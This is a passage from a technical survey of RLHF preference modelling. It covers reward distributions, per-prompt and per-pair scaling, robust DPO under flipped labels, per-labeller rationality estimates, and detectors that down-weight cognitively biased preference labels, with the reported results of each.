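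This is stronger evidence for prompt-level scaling than the MallowsPO results on Llama3-8B, because the gain is larger and the labels came from people. But the result comes from one training seed, and the interval reflects only the choice of prompts. The five pilot policies also made the method need much more computation than the constant-scale policy. The gain shows that adjusting the scale by prompt can be useful, even when it's unknown how much of the adjustment reflects disagreement between people.

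## Estimating the spread of reward for each answer

A scale for each prompt treats every answer to that prompt alike, but people disagree about some answers more than others. Nearly everyone may find a plain summary adequate, while a joke delights some readers and annoys the rest. Several reward models therefore give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. The mean measures people's average opinion of the answer, and the spread is meant to measure how much their opinions differ. But most preference data contain little information about spread, so a model can fit the data well with spreads that don't reflect disagreement.

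### Two normal scores with unequal spreads

Suppose a randomly chosen labeller's score for answer A comes from a normal distribution with mean m(A) and standard deviation s(A), and the score for B comes independently from another with mean m(B) and standard deviation s(B). The difference between the two scores is then also normal. Its mean is m(A) − m(B), and its variance is s(A)² + s(B)². The labeller picks A when the difference is above zero, so

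P(A preferred to B) = Φ( [m(A) − m(B)] / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trace this formula to Thurstone's work of 1927. In the table, A's mean is always one point higher than B's.

| s(A) | s(B) | Share preferring A | Chance that two labellers agree |
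|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 57% |
| 2 | 2 | 64% | 54% |

Bradley–Terry can reproduce each row, but only by shrinking the score gap from 2.5 to 0.6, as if the answers were closer in quality.

Unequal spreads also let the model fit data that break strong transitivity. If answers A, B and C have mean rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and A has a spread of 3 while the others have 0.5, then B beats C 92% of the time but A beats C only 74% of the time. The normal model still can't produce a cycle, because the answer with the higher mean always wins a majority of comparisons.

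As with κ, comparisons alone can't determine the unit of measurement, and the unit could differ from prompt to prompt. So a spread of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first prompt is more contested.

Fang and colleagues solve this by asking people whether each answer passes two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, the thresholds lie one standard deviation apart, so the mean and spread are both 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

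They report better reward models and policies on four datasets with divided votes. But they took the threshold labels from other reward models or language-model judges. A label computed from one model's score can't show what share of people would call the answer good, so the human votes are still the only evidence about disagreement.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, needs only ordinary choices. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the normal formula above. The categorical version instead spreads probability over a set of evenly spaced scores for each answer. It adds up the probability of every combination of scores in which the chosen answer scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

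The first test of the method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number. Above 0.8, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The method correctly gave a large spread only to the options above 0.8.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the researchers measured the share of variation in scores that differences between answers explain. This share, r², is the variance of the mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within answers. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two mixed together. The method detected that the mixed labels followed conflicting instructions without information about which instruction each label followed. The absolute values of r² are less informative, because the categorical version gave 0.63 instead of 0.89 on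 the same helpfulness data.

### Mean-variance models trained on every label

Zhang and colleagues analysed the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They kept the normal distribution but used more of the information labellers had recorded. Their model treats a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. If the mean gap is 1 and both spreads are 1, it predicts that 36% of labellers will significantly prefer A, 28% will slightly prefer A, 22% will call it a tie and 14% will prefer B. Training brings the predicted shares close to the observed ones. The fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the scores, because multiplying all means and spreads by ten would change the predicted share of ties.

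The model also accounts for people judging similar answers similarly. During training, it subtracts 2ρ · s(A) · s(B) from the variance of the difference, where the correlation ρ is proportional to the share of labellers who called the pair a tie.

The table compares reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy is the share of individual labels that the model predicts correctly. Detection is the earlier measure of how well a model identifies disputed pairs, where 0.5 is chance.

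| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

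The model in the second row uses the loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues, and its accuracy on MultiPref is close to guessing. The model in the third row predicts the same two numbers for each answer, so the richer labels and the loss that uses them matter at least as much as predicting a distribution. Even the best detection figure, 0.65, is modest. The distributional models also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers tuned how much the spread counts towards the mean-variance detection score, while the Bradley–Terry score had nothing to tune.

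### Ordinal scores from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the normal curve with nine probabilities. The language model reads a prompt and an answer, then assigns probabilities to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token. These probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, are the distribution of the answer's score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer scores strictly higher than the rejected one. In the framework's continuous version, Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every answer's score has a Gumbel distribution of the same fixed width. The nine-point version can only approximate Bradley–Terry.

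Nine-point scores can represent cyclic preferences, which normally distributed scores can't. Suppose A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But the method uses the mean score as the reward, and all three means are 5, so a policy trained on that reward would treat the answers as equal.

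The team trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 public preference pairs. They report gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but those models differed in more than the loss. On the same 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with the ordinal loss raised accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%.

An optional second stage uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to push scores into the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. On RewardBench, this cut the calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%. The test measures whether the model's confidence in these quality levels is justified, not whether its spread matches human disagreement.

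The estimated spread may not match the true spread, because different spreads can produce the same votes. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. The model fits this if B always scores 5 and A scores 9 with probability 60% and 1 otherwise. It fits equally well if A always scores 5 and B scores 1 with probability 60% and 9 otherwise. The votes therefore don't reveal whether A or B is the divisive answer. Comparisons with other answers can narrow this down, but the training pairs record only a winner and a loser.

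Direct tests show a limited relationship between predicted spread and human disagreement. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the predicted distributions had several peaks more often when repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2 disagreed. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance on three datasets, with predictions bunched in the middle of the range. Models trained to predict the whole distribution of ratings often did better than models trained to predict the variance directly. For image classifiers, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found similar correlations, of 0.24 to 0.55, between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement.

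### Fitting a scale to each pair

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, keep a single score per answer and fit a scale t to each recorded pair. The loss is

loss = −t · log σ( [r(chosen) − r(rejected)] / t ) + ρ · t

where ρ is a constant that the developer sets, and t must stay between a lower limit of 0.1 and an upper limit. At each training step, a few iterations of Newton's method find the best t for the pair, and then the network is updated. The scales are discarded after training.

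If the true vote share were known, the best t would be the lower limit for pairs with divided votes and the upper limit for pairs with a clear majority. With the settings that worked best for summarisation, the best t switches from the lower to the upper limit at about 72% agreement.

| Share preferring A | Bradley–Terry score gap | Score gap with adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 |
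| 70% | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 8.8 |

MallowsPO does the opposite, giving a prompt with more agreement a smaller optimal gap for the same vote share. It also fixes its scale before training and applies it to every pair on a prompt. Adaptive scaling has a separate t for each pair, which changes during training and can't be carried over to a new prompt.

With one label per pair, though, t can't measure disagreement. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to t to zero shows that, within its limits, the best t is about 1.06 times the absolute score gap the model predicts. So t is large wherever the model is confident, even if it ranks the pair wrongly. Hong and colleagues found that t rises with labellers' recorded confidence, but any model that predicts wider gaps for clearer preferences would produce this pattern.

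The method does change the shape of the loss. Over most of its range, the slope becomes 0.28 for pairs that the model ranks correctly and 0.72 for pairs that it ranks wrongly, so errors count 2.6 times as much as successes. The loss has almost a kink at zero. With the best settings for dialogue, the ratio is 1.9. Both ratios are close to estimates of human loss aversion, but this is a coincidence, because the team chose the settings for performance.

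In simulated robot control, with preference labels computed from the true reward, the method raised the best return on all three tasks, including from 2,918 to 3,177 on Ant. The evidence from language models is weaker. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Llama-2-7B's win rate against its starting point was 53.4% with DPO and 56.0% with a variant of the method that uses a smoother penalty on t. With 800 test prompts, this difference could be due to chance.

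### Choosing by a low quantile

Once a reward model predicts a spread, a developer can penalise answers that some people might strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues score each answer by the 1% quantile of its predicted reward, the value that the reward has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. An answer with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 scores about −2.7, and one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 scores about −0.2, so the second ranks higher despite its lower mean.

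They applied this to their earlier jailbreak test, where a harmful answer is good according to the helpfulness labels but bad according to the harmlessness labels. All the models in the table learned from a mix of both kinds of labels.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
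| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution gave worse results unless the researchers used the quantile, so the fair measure of the benefit is the fall from 25.1% to 13.4%. Using the quantile also lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and did not train a policy on the quantile.

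Choosing answers by a low quantile of reward avoids answers that some people would hate, but it can also exclude an answer that a minority badly needs and most people find useless. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the information is worth 10 points to 20% of customers and −1 to the rest, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it is better by 1.2 points on average, but its 1% quantile is −1, so it would be left out.

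### Flagging contested prompts

Zhang and colleagues used their rating model to find prompts that make a benchmark unfair. They studied WildBench, which uses a language model to judge answers to real user requests. For each prompt, they took answers from five leading models, multiplied each answer's predicted probability of a 1 rating by its predicted probability of a 5 rating, and averaged the results. They then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of these, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Eight of the 50 prompts were unclear. In six cases a model had asked the user for clarification, and it lost five of them.

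The flagged prompts are clearly worth reviewing by hand. But the researchers didn't read a sample of unflagged prompts, so we can't tell how much better the model's picks are than random ones.

### Keeping a 60/40 split

A developer may want the policy to reflect a division of opinion instead of avoiding it. Standard training often doesn't do this, even with a perfect reward model. If people prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and the reference model gives both equal probability, the trained policy chooses A 98% of the time at β = 0.1. The reference model can also distort the split. If it favours B by 90 to 10, the policy chooses A only 14% of the time at β = 1.

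In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one answer almost all the probability and the policy does too, regardless of the reward. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually split the probability between the two answers close to 100 to 0. They suspect that length is one cause, because each extra token lowers an answer's probability.

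Their alternative, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y|x)

The same steps as in DPO's derivation show that the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. The odds of A over B are then e^(r(A) − r(B)), or 1.5 to 1 in this example, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Finding these odds requires only the vote shares, which we can learn from comparisons, so it doesn't matter that comparisons can't reveal the spread of each answer's score.

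However, matching applies to individual texts, not to opinions. If view A can be worded one way and view B nine ways, and people prefer A's wording to each of B's in 60% of comparisons, the policy produces view A only 14% of the time.

The pure method also failed on real text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The researchers therefore kept the KL penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability. With this version, the KL divergence between the policy's split and the reward model's split on pairs of generated answers fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

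These are improvements, but the policies are still far from matching. A policy that always gave the majority's answer to a 60/40 question would score 0.51. The OPT model's answers also became about twice as long. The measured entropy of its output fell slightly, although the new term is supposed to increase variety.

### Telling disagreement from the model's own uncertainty

A wide distribution can mean that people disagree or that the reward model has seen too few similar examples. More training data would reduce the uncertainty caused by scarce examples but not the disagreement. A developer should collect labels or distrust the score when examples are scarce, and ask the user what they want or offer several views when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their method models disagreement and other hidden context, not a shortage of data.

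One can measure the model's own uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models with different random seeds or samples of the data, which *RewardUQ* (2026) describes as the predominant approach. The same paper treats a predicted variance as a measure of noise in the labels. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) measures both by training an ensemble of models that each predict a distribution. If three models give an answer means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a small spread, they haven't learned how good the answer is. If all three give a mean of 2 and a large spread, they consistently predict that the labels vary. Comparing scores across models this way requires a shared zero and unit, which models trained only on comparisons between answers don't have.

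Ensembles can't show whether labels vary because people hold different settled opinions or because each person wavers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that common methods can't reliably estimate from anonymous comparisons how much preferences vary between people, but that pairs of choices by the same person are enough. In a toy example, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered two annotators' separate preferences from labels that didn't record who gave them. That worked because the researchers assumed the correct model of the annotators, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

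*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives a simple rule for repeated questions. If two different labellers disagree about a pair 42% of the time, and one labeller asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time, the rule attributes the difference of 22 percentage points to lasting differences between people. It assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement, so labellers who remember their first answer will make opinions look more settled than they are.

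Repeating a question doesn't reveal indifference if labellers are forced to choose, so they also need an option to abstain or record a tie. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues had a program decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the answer or ask for more information. The program did little better than guessing when it had only ordinary choices, and it reliably identified all three cases only when it had both repeats and abstentions.

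Estimating the split between disagreement and inconsistency for every pair would be expensive. The simulations used 512 ordinary labels per question, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstain option. A developer could more realistically collect repeats for a sample of pairs and estimate the split for broad types of prompt.

Response times may be an easier source of information, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that the average strength of preference in a group whose preferences differ can be recovered from response times and choices together, but not from choices alone. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, and the paper warns that this amount may vary in practice between annotators and over time.

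## Correcting for unreliable and biased labellers

A labeller may pick an answer they wouldn't choose with clearer instructions or more care. *RE-PO* lists the usual causes in large datasets, including annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort or hostile feedback. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the share of noisy preferences at 20% to 40%. That figure includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones, so part of it is probably honest disagreement.

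To correct such labels, a researcher has to make an assumption about where the errors fall. The table lists four assumptions, from simplest to most detailed, where d is the score gap r(A) − r(B).

| What varies | Probability that the label favours A | What the method needs besides labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every label flips at the same rate e | (1 − e) · σ(d) + e · σ(−d) | An estimate of e |
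| κ for each labeller | σ(κ(labeller) · d) | Labellers' identities, and answers that several of them judged |
| κ for each kind of feedback | σ(κ(kind) · d) for comparisons | Responses to practice tasks with known scores |
| κ for each comparison | σ(κ(comparison) · d) | A bias detector, and some correctly labelled examples to tune it |

### A fixed rate of flipped labels

Suppose people's true choices follow Bradley–Terry, but each recorded label comes out the wrong way round with probability e, which is below one half. Let L be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L′ the loss with the two answers swapped. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses

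loss = (1 − e) · L + e · L′

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a different combination, called robust DPO:

loss = [ (1 − e) · L − e · L′ ] / (1 − 2e)

The change of sign makes the two methods shift the learned preference in opposite directions. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and one label in ten is flipped. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. The table shows where each loss is minimised at β = 0.1, given many labels for the pair.

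| Loss | Fitted share preferring A | Best gap in implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 10.5 nats |
| Conservative DPO | 69% | 8.1 nats |
| Robust DPO | 80% | 13.9 nats |

Robust DPO recovers the true share because its loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Conservative DPO moves further from the true share, but it can be useful when each pair has only one label, because it then stops at a fitted share of 90%, or a gap of 22 nats. With one label per pair, robust DPO widens the gap without limit, and its gradient is larger than ordinary DPO's at every point. *DPO-PRO* also limits overconfidence, by penalising it where the preference signal is weak.

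A third option is to train on the negative logarithm of the flip formula in the first table. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that the average of this loss over random flips differs from the clean loss, but with many labels per pair its optimum is also 80%. Like KTO, it gives little weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts.

The team first tested robust DPO on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 pairs after flipping 40% of the labels at random, as the method assumes. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. With a separate reward model and PPO, the conservative loss did help, raising the reward from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust loss reached 0.94.

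On Anthropic's real dialogue data, with e set to 0.1, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. This suggests that the correction is useful outside simulations, but it doesn't show that 10% of the labels are wrong, because robust DPO also gives every pair's gradient more weight than DPO does. DPO might get a similar benefit from a lower β or a higher learning rate.

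Noise also increases the amount of data needed. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions about the policy, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO without noise, which is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li study the effect of noise when training stops after a finite number of steps. They find that the damage depends on the noise rate, the distribution of preferences and the number of samples.

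Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate e by cross-validation. A developer could estimate it more directly by mixing in pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer paired with gibberish. Bradley–Terry predicts almost no errors on these pairs, so any errors labellers make on them are mostly flips.

The flip rate can't correct a bias that most labellers share. If three in four labellers fall for the same fallacy, the wrong answer gets 75% of the votes, and correcting for any flip rate below one half still leaves it with a majority.

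### A κ for each labeller

If one labeller picks the better answer in a pair 88% of the time and another does so 62% of the time, their log-odds are 2.0 and 0.5. The first labeller's κ is then four times the second's, whatever the true score gap. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) estimates these ratios and the scores together from the labellers' choices alone. In tests on agents that learn from people's advice about actions, the method did better than assuming that everyone is equally rational. The choices don't determine the absolute values of the labellers' κs, just as they don't determine a global κ.

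Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the same model to crowdworkers' comparisons. Let η be a worker's κ times the score gap between the chosen and rejected items. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Use the current estimates to give each comparison a weight w = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or 1/4 if η is 0.
2. Choose new scores and κs that make the sum of η/2 − w · η²/2 over all comparisons as large as possible.

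The weights replace the logistic function with a quadratic one. Finding the best scores with the κs fixed is then a standard least-squares problem, as is finding the best κs with the scores fixed, so the algorithm can alternate between updating the scores and the κs.

In this model, a worker who clicks at random has a κ of 0, and one who deliberately picks the worse item has a negative κ. Shejole and colleagues report that their algorithm handles both kinds of worker well. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) similarly learns a trust parameter for each expert, because filtering out unreliable experts fails when some are systematically wrong. But reversing the sign of every κ and every score doesn't change any predictions, so these methods must also assume that most labellers are trying to choose well.

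They also assume that one set of scores is right for everyone, which can be unfair to minorities. Suppose 80% of labellers like detailed answers and 20% like brief ones, and all of them are equally consistent. The model fits perfectly if the second group has a negative κ. It then counts each vote for a brief answer as evidence that the detailed one is better. Asking a question twice would expose someone who clicks at random, but it would not distinguish a saboteur from a person with unusual taste, since both are consistent. Questions with known right answers could tell them apart.

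### A κ for each kind of feedback

Labellers can also be more reliable in one task than another. Choosing between two answers, for instance, is usually easier than writing a good one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* treats each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, with

P(choosing option c) = exp(κ · r(c)) / sum over all options c′ of exp(κ · r(c′))

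For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with κ. To estimate κ, the researchers tell people what the reward is, ask them to respond as if it were their own goal, and pick the κ that makes their responses most probable. If one option is worth one point more than the other and people choose it 88% of the time, κ is 2. Because the reward's scale is known, this method gives κ itself and not just a ratio.

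In the experiments, people or simulated people navigated small grid worlds. Five responses for each of four practice rewards were enough to fit a κ that improved on the usual default of κ = 1, especially when the responses were very noisy. For simulated people with systematic biases, a fitted κ helped when the bias was short-sightedness or a focus on the most intense moments, but not when it was optimism about chance events. Even when it helped, it often did much worse than a model given the actual bias.

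If κ is uncertain, it is safer to set it too low than too high. Suppose a labeller picks an answer that is truly worse by one point. A model that assumes κ = 1 gives this mistake a probability of 27%, so the mistake is only weak evidence against the true scores. A model that assumes κ = 5 gives it a probability of 0.7%, and fitting that model will change the scores to make the mistake more probable. If the labeller makes no mistakes, the true reward still fits the choices as well as any other reward, even when κ is too low.

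The estimate of κ also affects which feedback to ask for. At low κ, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, because a demonstrator who acts almost at random has many uninformative actions to choose from. In a study of seven people, fitting κ helped with demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately difficult controls. It helped most when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference when the program used only comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly.

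Giving people a known reward is the hard part, as the researchers acknowledge. For language models, a developer could ask labellers to choose the answer with fewer planted factual errors, but someone who counts errors reliably may still be a poor judge of tone.

### When the model of the labeller is wrong

The simulated biases in that study follow Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021). *Human irrationality* found that an irrational person can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one, if the observer has the right model of the irrationality. For example, a labeller who never errs always picks A, whether A is better by 0.1 points or by 10. A labeller who makes random errors with κ = 1 picks A 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so an observer can estimate the gap from the error rate. But the paper also found that treating a systematic bias as random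 error could be worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the human model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect. A modest error in the reward can still have a large effect in training. For example, if labellers' liking for long answers adds 0.5 points to the fitted score, the best policy at β = 0.1 favours long answers by an extra 5 nats.

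Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep Bradley–Terry but try to limit the damage when it is wrong. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model to predict people's choices. In the dialogue experiment, this is the general preference model, which can represent cycles. The main training then minimises

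loss on the recorded labels − loss on the same pairs with predicted labels + loss on new pairs with predicted labels

The reference model writes the new pairs, and the auxiliary model supplies all the predicted labels. If the reference model also wrote the recorded pairs, the last two terms cancel on average. But the second term tends to rise and fall with the first, so subtracting it removes some of the randomness from using a limited sample of pairs.

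On Anthropic's dialogue data, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on how randomly the models sampled their answers. The range was 59% to 72% against robust DPO and 68% to 81% against conservative DPO. VRPO used a different basic loss from DPO, but that loss by itself did worse than DPO, so it doesn't explain the gain. The extra labels might explain it, because none of the nine baselines trained on the auxiliary model's predictions, and Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that labels from a separate preference model can improve offline training by themselves. VRPO's advantage was smaller on a summarisation task where the reference model had not written the recorded answers.

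VRPO brings training closer to the best Bradley–Terry fit that unlimited data would give, but it doesn't change that fit. If labellers consistently reward length, training with VRPO will too, so the method is "robust" in a narrower sense than the word might suggest.

### Lowering κ when a detector finds bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives every comparison its own κ. Its main example is the Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

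A language model acts as the bias detector. It reads the question and both answers and estimates the probability D that the recorded choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison's κ is then

κ = σ(k · (θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply κ falls around it. With the settings for the larger dataset, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a choice with D = 0.3 gets a κ of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The reward model trains on

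loss = −log σ( κ · [r(chosen) − r(rejected)] )

The detector scores the chosen answer rather than the situation, so a labeller who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high κ even though the problem tends to cause mistakes. On the smaller dataset, scoring only the response gave 54.6% correct answers, while scoring only the situation gave 9.4%, no better than ordinary training.

Both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger known biases. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. For each question, they created three training pairs that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the correct one. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train Mistral-7B with GRPO.

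GPT-5.2 Thinking scored the BRU pairs and identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. For CogBias, the researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct compare the two answers in both orders. It was systematically wrong on some biases, so they used 20 labelled examples per bias to decide when to reverse its scores. After this correction, it was right on 82.2% of validation pairs. They also chose k and θ using validation data with known answers, so the method needs some correct labels even though the detector isn't trained on them.

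The table shows how often Mistral-7B chose the correct answer on 2,900 CogBias test questions, where random guessing would score 50%. Before training, the model scored 42.4%.

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed κ = 1 | κ from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of κ (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) and random values did about as badly as κ = 1 at the three-to-one ratio. On BRU, the detector raised accuracy from about 10% to 49.2%. That was 8.3 points above the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not significant. On CogBias, training with the detector improved Qwen3-8B from 45.8% to 60.0%, so the method isn't specific to Mistral.

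The training did little harm elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the trained Mistral model scored 0.5 points lower than the untrained one (95% interval −1.1 to 0.0). The evidence that the model learned something general about bias is weaker. After training on BRU, it correctly answered 44.3% of 100 CogBias questions on anchoring, up from 37.7%, but both scores are below chance.

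Results for individual biases depended almost entirely on how often the detector was right. Accuracy improved over fixed κ by more than 80 points for all 21 biases on which the detector was right more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

### Is the method more than a filter?

Comparing the detector with fixed values of κ is a weak test of whether κ is the right way to use it. For a question with three biased labels and one correct label, the best fixed-κ score gap is log(3)/κ in favour of the wrong answer. That is 1.1 points at κ = 1 and 11 points at κ = 0.1, so changing κ rescales the reward without changing which answer scores higher. GRPO usually standardises rewards within each group of answers, which removes much of the difference in scale. The fixed-κ runs are therefore close to a single baseline that learns from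 mostly wrong labels.

The detector can reverse the order. At the start of training, each label changes the scores in proportion to its κ, so the correct answer scores higher if its label has more than three times the κ of each biased label. With a κ of 0.95 for the correct label and 0.05 for each biased label, the correct answer scores about 2.6 points higher.

But simpler uses of the detector would also reverse the order. A developer could discard every pair with D above 0.4, or keep them and multiply each pair's loss by κ. The two ways of using κ can lead to different score gaps, as with MallowsPO's dispersion factor, but in this example the same threefold condition decides which answer wins. Because k is high, the formula also behaves much like a filter. With k = 100, the setting for BRU, a score 0.05 above the threshold reduces κ to less than 0.01. Horter and colleagues don't report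 a comparison with filtering or loss weighting, so their results show that the detector is useful but not that it should change κ.

The paper also lacks a baseline that ignores the preference labels and trains on the detector's predictions. The calibrated detector was right on 82.2% of validation pairs, while the trained model was right on 67.6% of test questions. With equal numbers of correct and biased labels, the trained model reached 82.7%, about the same as the detector. The method may therefore mostly be transferring the detector's predictions to the policy, with the biased labels making the transfer less accurate.

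The researchers also tested the method with a worse detector, adding noise to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The resulting κs still favoured correct labels on balance, but the researchers only recalculated the κs and didn't retrain the model. A small advantage for correct labels would not be enough to overcome a three-to-one majority.

The biggest limitation is that all the preferences were simulated. The researchers decided which answer was biased and how often the labellers chose it. Real labellers compare long answers, where a bias may be one of many influences on their choice, and nobody knows the right choice in advance. A better test would collect people's choices under time pressure, ask the same people again after they had time to check the facts, and see whether the detector identifies the choices they changed.

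### Who decides which preferences count

A κ near 0 gives a labeller's choice almost no weight in that comparison. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model determine the truth despite people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, but they say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may save people effort, but a model shouldn't inherit them, because its users may accept its answers with little questioning.

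This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the right answer. It is less convincing for judgements about tone, risk or level of detail, where a labeller may have made an unusual choice deliberately. The formula assigns a κ to any comparison the detector scores, so it doesn't restrict the method to well-studied situations. Because choices alone can't distinguish values from biases, developers can't tell from the preference data when the detector has mistaken one for the other. They could reduce the risk of such mistakes by showing labellers a sample of the flagged choices, explaining the suspected bias, and asking whether they want to change their answer.

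### Changing how people are asked

Another remedy is to collect choices that fit the preference model better in the first place. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle earns or loses points as it moves across a grid. They taught people the scoring rules, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

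People can judge a path by its total reward, which is the points earned along the way, or by its regret, which is how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. The two can conflict. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win brings a high reward, but it was still a poor decision. A model trained on the assumption that people use one rule can learn the wrong goal if they use the other.

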